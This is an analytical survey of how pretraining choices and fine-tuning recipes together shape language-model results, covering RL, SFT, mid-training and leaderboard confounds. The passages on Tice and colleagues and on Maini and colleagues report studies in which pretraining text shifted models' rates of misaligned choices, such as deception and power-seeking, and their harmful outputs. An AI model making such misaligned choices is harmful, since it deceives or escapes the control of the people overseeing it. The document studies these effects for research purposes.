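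Two true base models from other families behaved similarly. With the instruction, the best of eight runs raised Qwen2.5-7B from about 44% to 91.5% and Llama 3.1 8B from 25.5% to 64.0%. Without it, no run on either model gained more than 10 points. Llama's average fell even with the instruction, so with only one or two seeds, random rewards would probably have appeared not to work on it.

### Reinforcement learning after 4 billion tokens

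In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) got reinforcement learning to work far earlier. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model with OLMo 2's architecture from scratch on 50 billion tokens, then applied three recipes to checkpoints from that run: GRPO with correct rewards, SFT on worked solutions, and SFT followed by GRPO. They continued each post-training run until it stopped improving.

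On a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised the GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, GRPO alone beat SFT alone and matched SFT followed by GRPO, even though it never used a worked solution. But the SFT recipe had only one solution per problem. When Bansal and colleagues used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT followed by GRPO did best.

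On checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, GRPO failed on some seeds, and the published scores come only from runs that worked. The 18% is therefore the score of a successful run, not an average over all seeds. Reinforcement learning seems to become possible at about 4 billion tokens of pretraining and reliable at about 10 billion, at least for this model.

Correct rewards did almost nothing for OLMo 2 7B's arithmetic, even though the model had seen more than a hundred times as much text. The most likely reason for the difference is the kind of text. Bansal and colleagues pretrained on part of DOLMino, the collection that Ai2 assembled for OLMo 2's mid-training. A fifth of their mix was high-quality mathematics, so their model had seen roughly 0.8 billion tokens of it by the 4-billion-token checkpoint. Mao and colleagues also stopped after 500 small updates, while Bansal and colleagues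 trained to convergence. Neither study shows how many tokens reinforcement learning needs in general.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of data more directly on MATH, where GRPO did less well than SFT. They pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text, and separately trained the 1-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher before and after GRPO but didn't gain more from it. The extra text increased the gain substantially, and GRPO then matched SFT. The extra text also made pretraining a fifth longer, but the larger model's results suggest that a generally better base model isn't enough to increase the gain, so the kind of text is the more likely cause.

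They also found that checkpoints that solved more problems in at least one of several tries scored higher after GRPO. This may explain the result for OLMo 2's two checkpoints at 3.5%. Mao and colleagues matched them on a single answer per question, and the later one might have solved more problems with several tries.

### Does long pretraining make fine-tuning harder?

With correct rewards, more pretraining generally made reinforcement learning work better. The evidence on SFT is mixed.

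In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a base model from the research group EleutherAI, to choose the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. Pythia's pretraining used one collection of text throughout, so its checkpoints differ in the amount of data seen and the learning rate but not in the kind of data. A problem's difficulty is its *lookahead*, the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right path from a wrong one. Training began with a lookahead of 1 and added 1 each time the model reached 98% accuracy.

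The table gives the computing that each checkpoint needed, in PFLOPs (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations), and the lookahead it had reached after 500,000 PFLOPs.

| Pretraining tokens | To reach lookahead 8 | To reach lookahead 24 | Final lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 billion | 9,950 | 259,000 | 27 |
| 21 billion | 3,790 | 203,000 | 27 |
| 210 billion | 1,040 | 27,700 | 57 |
| About 300 billion (finished model) | 1,070 | 28,200 | 52 |

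The checkpoint trained on 210 billion tokens needed about a ninth as much compute to reach a lookahead of 24 as the one trained on 2.1 billion. The finished model did slightly worse than the checkpoint before it, but with one run each this could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues trained every checkpoint with a learning rate chosen for the finished model, which may have made the early checkpoints perform worse than they could have. When they trained the same architecture from random weights, the best learning rate was almost four times as high.

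Longer pretraining can also make the result depend more on which dataset the recipe uses. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B separately on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations about being helpful and harmless, and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A judge model then compared the two fine-tuned models' answers on AlpacaEval. As pretraining went on, the Anthropic-HH model's win rate fell from 14% to 9%.

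The gap between two recipes widened from the early rows of the grid to the late ones, which is an interaction between checkpoint and recipe. Li and colleagues conclude that "overtrained" bases are more sensitive to a mismatch between training and test data. But a win rate only compares two models, so the Anthropic-HH model may not have got worse. Later checkpoints may just have learned more from AlpacaFarm, whose instructions resemble those in the test. The model's loss on AlpacaFarm text after training on Anthropic-HH would be better evidence, but Li and colleagues describe it as rising in one part of the paper and levelling off in another.

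*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim. As Li and colleagues summarise it, excessive pretraining can make a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that it performs worse after SFT. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining".

One reason this needn't contradict the other results is that the lengths of pretraining differed. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens per parameter and Pythia-1.4B finished at about 210, whereas OLMo 2 1B saw about 4 trillion tokens, or roughly 4,000 per parameter. Overtraining could set in after the point where the smaller experiments stopped. Mao and colleagues' checkpoints went up to about 560 tokens per parameter, and correct rewards still worked well on them.

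The other reason is that Huang and colleagues compared the checkpoints only on the task used for training. A checkpoint that is sensitive to weight changes could learn a new task quickly and still lose more of its other abilities. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, SFT lowered the average score on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left it almost unchanged. An overtraining effect might therefore appear with SFT but not with reinforcement learning.

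Using the same learning rate for every checkpoint could also produce an apparent overtraining effect, if a rate that suits an early checkpoint is too high for a later, more sensitive one. If the later checkpoint can learn the new task at a lower rate without losing other abilities, it needs different settings but is no harder to fine-tune.

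## Changing one feature of pretraining and repeating the recipe

When a recipe works better on Qwen than on Llama, any of the many differences between the two families could be the reason, including the order of their training stages. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Meta extended Llama 3.1's context length before mid-training, while Alibaba extended Qwen 2.5's afterwards.

Researchers can avoid this problem by making two base models that differ in one chosen feature and applying the same recipe to both. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, that feature caused the difference. This is the strongest form of the design, but it also takes the most compute. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours of H100 GPU time. A version that needs less compute starts from a finished base model and continues training copies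 of it on different data.

### Teaching Llama to check its work

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used the version that needs less compute to explain a gap between Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both base models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning (PPO, with rewards for correct answers), Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

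Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions that showed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen, closing a gap of about 30 points. Fine-tuning on solutions with the same habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30–35%, so the gain came from the habits rather than the extra length.

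Fine-tuning on solutions changes the recipe, so the researchers also tried changing the base model. They collected one set of mathematical web pages that showed the habits and another that showed few of them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets in the same format of question, thinking and answer. The researchers then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one of the sets. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on pages with the habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the other copy improved little.

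This is good evidence that a small amount of text can change how well reinforcement learning works on a base model. The two sets may have differed in other ways, though, since pages that show checking and backtracking may also contain harder problems. The result also doesn't prove that a base model must have these habits before reinforcement learning starts. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Mistral Small 24B almost never checked its work or backtracked beforehand, yet it gained 27 points on MATH-500.

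### Mid-training Llama on mathematics

*OctoThinker* started from the same two bases but used competition mathematics and GRPO. Qwen improved substantially, while Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. Llama's answers typically began with a boxed answer and then repeated themselves until they reached the 4,096-token limit.

The team mid-trained copies of Llama on 20 billion tokens from different collections of mathematical web pages. Copies trained on two of the collections, FineMath-4plus and MegaMath-Web-Pro, had fairly similar scores before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then improved the MegaMath copy much more, and the FineMath copy fell into the same repetition as the original Llama. In a longer run, checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the later one did better after it, so testing only the base models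 would have missed both differences.

The team trained the final models on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical web text, then on 20 billion tokens of a mixture with more worked solutions. For the mixture with long reasoning, the table shows average scores on four mathematics tests before reinforcement learning.

| Llama size | Original base | After 200 billion tokens | After 20 billion more |
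|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3.3 | 15.3 | 16.1 |
| 3B | 10.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| 8B | 21.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 |

After reinforcement learning, the 3B version performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, so mid-training closed essentially all of the gap on these tests. Versions trained on two other mixtures scored slightly lower.

However, the recipe changed during the project. To stop training from collapsing on the mid-trained Llama models, the team adopted a new prompt and raised the limit on answer length in stages. These settings may suit Llama better than Qwen.

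The mid-training data also overlapped with what a post-training recipe would normally provide. The team chose worked solutions that resembled the test questions. In the long-reasoning mixture, 30% of the last 20 billion tokens, or about 6 billion, were reasoning traces distilled from DeepSeek models. The dataset DeepSeek used to distill R1 into Llama had about 4.3 billion tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from distillation. The comparison of web pages is less affected by this problem, because neither collection consisted of model-written reasoning traces. Its result also agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding that text rich in mathematics increased the gain from reinforcement learning, whereas a larger model did not.

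### Changing how pretraining text portrays AI

Tice and colleagues used the design to study behavior instead of reasoning. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 2,671 scenarios, based on texts about AI safety, in which an AI chooses between an aligned and a misaligned action. For each scenario, other language models generated about 2,800 documents in which the AI takes the aligned action and a similar number in which it takes the misaligned one. The researchers trained some base models on one kind of document throughout pretraining, where it made up about 1% of the text. They trained others on it only in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end. For another base model, they filtered most text about AI out of the training data.

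All the base models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices when the prompt says only that the model is an AI.

| Pretraining text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 41.0 | −3.7 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 31.4 | +0.5 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | +3.2 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | −24.0 |
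| Aligned AI, at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 | +13.5 |
| Misaligned AI, at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 | −26.0 |

The same recipe had very different effects on these bases. It cut the range across them from about 73 points to 35, but it didn't erase the effect of pretraining.

The fairest comparison is between aligned and misaligned documents, because they cover the same scenarios and come from the same process. After post-training, the two base models differed by 14.4 points when the documents appeared throughout pretraining and by 33.1 when they appeared at the end. Tice and colleagues had based the documents on the test scenarios, so they also tested 1,503 scenarios with no matching documents. The differences were still 9.5 and 29.1 points, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

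The effect of the misaligned documents is less clear. The base that saw them throughout made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the ordinary base did, while the base that saw them at the end made more. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. The results could also be due to chance, because they pretrained each version only once. They have no clear explanation for why the base that saw misaligned AI throughout also became less misaligned at the start of mid-training, even though the share of bad examples hadn't changed.

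Post-training removed most of the differences on a separate test of personality traits such as narcissism, so not every effect of pretraining persists. The safety examples in the recipe mainly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the test scenarios concerned deception, power-seeking and similar risks. A recipe aimed at those risks might have reduced the differences further. The experiments also didn't include reinforcement learning or long tasks in which the models could act on a misaligned choice.

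### Safety differences that reappear

In *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), 1.7-billion-parameter base models with different pretraining seemed equally safe after safety training, but a difference in safety reappeared with further training. The safety-pretrained model had learned from harmful web text that a language model had rewritten to explain the dangers, as well as from refusals and moral lessons. Harmful passages in its pretraining data also contained a special tag.

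| Stage | Harmful outputs, ordinary pretraining | Harmful outputs, safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After instruction and safety tuning | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8% | About 8% |

After the second stage of Maini and colleagues' experiment, the base appeared not to matter. Both models scored near zero, and scores that low can hide differences between bases, just as scores near a ceiling can. Fine-tuning on harmless mathematics then undid much of the safety tuning on the ordinary model but not on the other. When a recipe makes two bases look alike, it is therefore worth training both a little further on something unrelated and testing them again.

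The recipe differed slightly between the two models in the table because the safety-pretrained model's instruction tuning also included tagged examples. The researchers tested the other changes without tags and measured harmful outputs after the GSM8K stage.

| Pretraining data | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
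| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Without tags, safety pretraining roughly halved the rate. Maini and colleagues credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but the refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and the moral lessons by 5.1. These reductions might differ if the researchers added the ingredients in another order.

Removing harmful text alone seemed to make the model slightly less safe, while Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers removed different text and ran different tests.

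### Changing the architecture while keeping the data

In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) pretrained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, varying the architecture but using the same tokenizer and the same 140 billion tokens in the same order. They then extended each model's context length with the same recipe, using 10 billion tokens of long documents. This recipe is closer to mid-training than to post-training, but the logic of the experiment is the same.

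The researchers varied four features, mostly to do with attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens:

- *Query-key normalization* rescales the vectors that attention compares, which makes training more stable.
- *Grouped-query attention* makes several attention heads share some of their calculations, which saves memory.
- *Sliding windows* limit most layers to the last 4,096 tokens.
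- A shorter pretraining context uses sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

Each of these features has appeared in the Llama, Qwen or Olmo families. On HELMET, a set of tests with long inputs, the models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 at a length of 32,000 tokens. The number of these features in a model explained 67% of the variance in its score, or 61% when the researchers predicted each model's score from the others. The remaining third comes from chance and from details that the count ignores. These models were all trained on the same data, so architecture would explain a different share of the variance among models from different companies, whose data also varies.

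Chance accounts for a sizeable part of the differences in scores. Four pairs of models differed only in their random starting weights, and their scores differed by between 1.2 and 4.5 points. Pretraining on shorter sequences or adding sliding windows lowered scores by only 1 to 2 points on average, which could easily be noise. Combinations of features had larger effects. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. A researcher who changed only one feature of a single base could therefore conclude that sliding windows are harmless.

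As in *OctoThinker*, tests of the base models were poor predictors of later performance. Average scores on 16 ordinary short benchmarks before the context extension explained only 17% of the variance in later HELMET scores.

Bertsch and colleagues also varied the recipe on three of the models. A second method of extending the context gave lower scores but the same ranking. With the original method, the worst architecture still scored lower after training on 50 billion tokens of long documents than the Llama 3 architecture did after 1 billion. One unsuitable recipe is therefore unlikely to explain these differences between bases.

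With the same data and recipe, the Llama 3 architecture scored 52.4 and the Qwen 3 architecture 46.9. The gap is only a little larger than the largest difference between random starts, but it is a reason not to assume that any difference between Llama and Qwen comes from their pretraining data.

### When pretraining resembles the recipe

Many of the successful changes to pretraining used data that could just as well have been used in post-training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA measured how much this matters for software agents, which use tools to carry out programming tasks over many steps. Their models were much larger than those in the other experiments.

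A 30-billion-parameter Nemotron base received 500 billion tokens of mid-training on code repositories, records of code changes and agent traces. The base with mid-training and the base without it then went through the same SFT. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software problems, mid-training raised the score after SFT from 60.7 to 64.5. On a multilingual version, the score rose from 55.8 to 62.8. In a 120-billion-parameter model, 280 billion tokens of mid-training raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 72.9 to 74.3.

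An earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens separated the agent traces from the rest of the data. These are the scores after identical SFT.

| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 |
| Without agent traces | 60.5 | 57.1 |
| With agent traces | 63.5 | 59.6 |

The traces made up 10–15% of the mixture but accounted for 3.0 of the 3.8 points gained on SWE-bench Verified. Singhal and colleagues kept the traces separate from the SFT data, but both were the same kind of material and used the same chat template. Much of the apparent benefit of a better base may therefore come from training it on SFT-like data before post-training begins. The base without mid-training was also trained on 100 billion fewer tokens in total, so some of the gain could come from extra training of any kind.

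The overlap is complete if developers mix the fine-tuning dataset into pretraining. A model pretrained on specialist data in this way can do better after fine-tuning on the same data than a model that sees it only during fine-tuning, even if both are fine-tuned until further training stops helping. The first model may also forget less of its general knowledge. So the result can depend on when a model sees the data as well as on what the data contains.

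Maini and colleagues' warning tags provide a rough test of whether it matters when the tags are introduced. The model pretrained with the tags produced harmful outputs about 8% of the time after the GSM8K stage, compared with about 30% for the model trained with them only in instruction tuning. But the first model was also trained on far more tagged text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

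A better experiment would put the same block of data in mid-training, in the recipe, in both or in neither, with neutral text filling any gaps so that every model trains on the same number of tokens. If the data helps equally in either place, the improvement depends on the data's content, and whether to attribute it to the base or the recipe is mostly a choice of label. If the data helps more in mid-training, pretraining contributes something that the recipe can't easily replace.

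Such an experiment would also need longer post-training than most of these. Gandhi and colleagues used 250 steps of reinforcement learning, and neither Tice and colleagues nor Singhal and colleagues used any. All the models except NVIDIA's had at most about 8 billion parameters. Larger models or longer post-training might shrink the effects of pretraining, or reveal others that these experiments were too small to detect. Pretraining each version at least twice would show which of the smaller differences are real.

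## Using public fine-tunes as evidence when no experiment was run

Few researchers can afford to pretrain several base models, or even to fine-tune many existing ones with many recipes. But developers have already published thousands of fine-tuned models, usually stating which base they started from, and many of these models have scores on the same tests. Researchers can compare these scores without training anything.

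The largest collection is the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested models with public weights. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page reports more than 11,000 models tested since 2023 and lists the leaderboard as an archived project. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that the second version held results for 4,576 models on six benchmarks when it stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The leaderboard's creators considered it obsolete because it didn't test newer reasoning and agent abilities. The scores are still public, but they don't cover models released after submissions closed.

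### The regression

The simplest analysis uses the model for a controlled grid without its interaction term:

yₘ = μ + α_b + β_r + εₘ

Here yₘ is the score of public model m, which has base b and recipe r. As before, α_b and β_r are the effects of the base and the recipe, but the regression has to estimate them jointly because some combinations are much more common than others. The base effect covers everything about the base, including its size. The last term, εₘ, now includes the learning rate, undisclosed data and the developer's skill as well as noise between seeds.

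The interaction term is missing because estimating it requires scores for both recipes on both bases, and most combinations of base and recipe have no public model. If a recipe appears on only one base, its effect can't be separated from its interaction with that base. If every Qwen model used one recipe and every Llama model another, even the main effects of base and recipe couldn't be separated.

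Published models for working with tables differed in both base model and fine-tuning data, so Deng and colleagues had to retrain them to separate the two effects. They also point out that the same data can produce a higher score on a stronger base, so a published model's score may understate what its dataset can do.

The coefficients measure the effects of bases and recipes only if εₘ is unrelated to which base and recipe the developer chose. Researchers running an experiment can arrange this by treating every cell alike, but developers of public models have no reason to do so.

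### How selection creates a base effect

Suppose bases A and B are equally good. A fine-tuning run on either one is equally likely to score 50, 60 or 70, depending on luck and settings. A is more popular and has better tools, so each team working on A makes two attempts and publishes the better one. Each team working on B makes one attempt and publishes it.

| Published score | Share of models on A | Share of models on B |
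|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 60 | 3/9 | 1/3 |
| 70 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| **Average** | **64.4** | **60.0** |

The regression would estimate a base effect of 4.4 points, even though the true effect is zero. With 1,000 public models on each base, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, so the false effect would look very well established. If teams made the second attempt only when using recipe 1 on base A, the same selection would create a false interaction.

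Selection can also make a real difference look smaller. Suppose that runs on a weaker base, C, score 40, 50 or 60, so B is 10 points better on average. If teams publish only scores of 60 or more, the published averages are 65 for B and 60 for C, which halves the gap.

This kind of selection does happen. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. It found that an undisclosed policy let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and release only the best.

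Several other problems would remain even if developers published every run:

- Skilled teams may choose the most promising bases, so a base's coefficient includes some of their skill.
- Many public models are fine-tunes of other fine-tunes, so they inherit an earlier recipe. A hundred descendants of one successful model are far from a hundred independent results.
- A merge combines the weights of several models, so it has no single recipe and may have more than one base.
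- Developers often describe their recipes only roughly, so models with the same label may have been through different training.

Leaderboard scores can also be wrong. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face re-scored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its scoring program had rejected correct mathematics answers because of their formatting. The average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

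### What researchers have found in the scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for patterns across 77 public base models from 21 families. Three combinations of benchmark scores accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues treat these combinations as measures of capability, S, and relate them to training compute, C, and to the error rate E on a harder task:

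S ≈ θ_f ln C + ν_f

ln(E/(1 − E)) ≈ βS + α

With three capabilities, βS is a weighted sum of their scores. The coefficients θ_f and ν_f vary between families, so one family can get more capability than another from the same compute. But β and α are the same for every family, so two models with equal capability scores should do equally well on the harder task, whatever their pretraining.

If this also held for post-training, a base's benchmark scores would be enough to predict how well a recipe would work on it. Ruan and colleagues did predict the gains from what they call post-training interventions, but the two they name, chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting over several answers, don't change the model's weights. Experiments that did train the models are evidence against this. OLMo 2 checkpoints with the same arithmetic score responded very differently to reinforcement learning,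 as did *OctoThinker*'s versions of Llama.

Kearns later analysed 4,395 models from the leaderboard, using 19 reasoning tasks. Using a standard factor analysis to look for hidden abilities behind the scores, Kearns found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns argues that this factor mostly stands for model size, but the number of parameters explained less than half of its variance (R² = 0.474), so size may be only part of it. The analysis had no term for the base model or the amount of pretraining data, either of which could account for some of the rest. Kearns does not claim to have identified causes.

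Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) make a causal claim from more than 1,500 leaderboard models in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They conclude that general problem-solving improves instruction following, which in turn improves mathematical reasoning. They control for the base model because a strong base can raise many scores at once and make unrelated skills seem connected.

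Controlling for the base model improves the analysis substantially, but it doesn't control for the recipe. A developer who trains on both instructions and mathematics will raise both scores, even if neither skill helps the other. The link from instruction following to mathematics could also come partly from answer format.

### Training on the test task

A base model can score well because its developers prepared it for the type of question in the test, even if it never saw the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. Examples include adding instruction data to pretraining and choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores.

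They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices, using this regression:

A = α·max(0, ln C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy starts to rise with compute once ln C passes the threshold c. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

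After running the regression, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' remaining advantage was small and not statistically significant. Fine-tuning only the older models also recreated a gap of about the original size. The regression alone could have misled us into concluding that pretraining had become much more efficient.

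Another experiment helps to rule out memorised questions as the main cause. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored each answer by its probability as a continuation of the question. When they listed the same answers as options A to D, the newer models did much better than the older ones. Both versions use the same questions, so the newer models seem to have been better at the multiple-choice format. This finding is about the average model, so it doesn't rule out contamination in particular models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

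The adjustment also changed comparisons between families. Qwen 1.5 had looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia at any given amount of compute, but after the adjustment the three families followed similar trends. The 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

So a large base effect in public scores can come from practice that a recipe could also supply. However, the mathematics data came to about 200 million tokens, used three times. With that much training, as with distillation, equal scores afterwards don't show that the bases knew the same things beforehand. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that newer pretraining was no better, since the apparent progress at a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth but didn't disappear.

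Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and used validation questions to choose the best of three learning rates. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agree. τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and about 88% after it.

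Many of the interactions between model and benchmark in public scores therefore seem to come from unequal preparation. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a 14B model is likely to beat a 70M one on any benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence about two bases of similar size. It also covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that bases would keep the same order under reinforcement learning.

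### What released models forget

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) compares nearly 30 released models with the checkpoints they started from. Both models in a pair answer the same questions, so differences between bases can't distort the comparison within a pair.

Average scores can hide forgetting. If post-training makes a model miss 10 questions it used to get right and get right 10 it used to miss, its score stays the same. Harmon and colleagues therefore separately count *forgetting* (questions right before and wrong after) and *backward transfer* (wrong before and right after).

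On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are only luck. For k options, with accuracy a before post-training and b after it, Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting due to chance as:

((1 − a)/(k − 1)) × (1 − b)

The first part of the formula estimates the share of questions that the model guessed correctly before post-training, and the second is its error rate afterwards. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer becomes right, raw forgetting is 10%. Under the formula, 2% is due to chance, which leaves 8%, although the paper gives about 6%.

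The correction is probably too small. It assumes that a question the model guessed correctly is no more likely than any other to be wrong on a retest. But if the model still doesn't know the answer, a new guess among four options will be wrong 75% of the time. Take a model that knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the rest, for a score of 80%. If it took the test twice with no training in between, about 5% of its answers would change from right to wrong. The formula would remove only 1.3 of those 5 points, leaving 3.7 points that look like forgetting. A stricter measure, which counts only results that repeat across seeds, gave similar trends, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

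Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting (moderate means 10–20%). The losses were largest in culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. Reasoning training from a base model caused similar forgetting and larger gains. Some of the apparent forgetting was a change of format. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct seemed to show forgetting in every category, mainly because it often didn't follow the prompt's instructions.

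The lack of control matters most for instruction-tuned models that developers trained further on large reasoning datasets, because these models differ in starting model, size, subject matter and training method at once. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results and called for better controls.

In an appendix, Harmon and colleagues group the reasoning models by one factor at a time. They found that models trained on a narrow range of subjects forgot more than those trained on a mixture, which is plausible, but the groups still differ in other ways. They also found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, but in the controlled experiments by Bansal and colleagues, SFT lowered scores outside mathematics and reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Differences in data between the public models could have hidden such an effect. The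 labels are also uncertain, since Harmon and colleagues list OpenThinker3 as an SFT model in one place and describe it as a product of reinforcement learning in another.

### Making the evidence usable

Matched models are more informative than a regression over all available models. For example, the three public versions of Llama 3.1 70B form a row of the grid, and the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 form most of a column. Researchers can retest such models with the same prompts and scoring program, which at least removes the errors in published scores.

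The developer also needs to document the recipe well enough for someone else to repeat it, including the data, the settings, the exact starting checkpoint and the number of runs tried. Without the number of runs, we can't tell how much of a high score comes from picking the best run.

Researchers should also check each model's stated base, for example by comparing weights. Harmon and colleagues measured how far training had moved some models' weights, relative to the size of the starting weights. The change was 0.6% for s1.1, 1.8% for OpenThinker, about 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Two models whose weights differ by 1% are almost certainly related, but a large difference doesn't prove that they are unrelated, because Qwen2.5-Coder descends from Qwen2.5.

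Another method is to compare the probabilities that models give to the same texts, as *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) does for a large collection of public models. In a similar map by Harada and colleagues, fine-tuned models clustered almost perfectly by base, so a model that lies far from its stated base is worth checking further. After these checks, researchers can leave out merges and calculate standard errors that treat all the descendants of one base as a group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly grouped models by family.

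The public models should agree with a controlled grid wherever the two overlap. Itzhak and colleagues used public fine-tunes to check a pattern they had already found in their own runs. If the gap between two bases is larger in the public scores than in a controlled comparison, selection or unequal preparation is a likely reason. Where a recipe's data and code are public, researchers can also run it on the second base themselves, which fills in the missing combination of base and recipe with a few runs.

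## Testing whether the base had the ability or the recipe taught it

A complete grid shows how much scores change with the base and with the recipe. Researchers often also want to infer whether a base already had an ability or the recipe taught it. Four such inferences are common, but each can be wrong.

### The recipe failed, so the base lacked the ability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, controlled how often a model solved a problem before reinforcement learning. The problem, from AIME 2025, asks how many integer pairs (x, y) with both values between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards the correct answer and another away from it.

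They then trained all three versions on this one problem with two different rewards. The *sparse* reward was 1 for an answer of 117 and 0 for anything else. The *dense* reward also gave partial credit. A second language model checked each solution for five steps, worth 0.05 to 0.25 each. An answer of 118, which comes from counting (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in 128 tries.

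| Starting model | Before | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards the answer | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Unmodified | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Fine-tuned away from the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dense result shows that the unmodified model could learn to solve the problem reliably, so the sparse recipe failed because it gave the model too little to learn from. From the sparse result alone, we might have concluded that the model couldn't do this kind of algebra.

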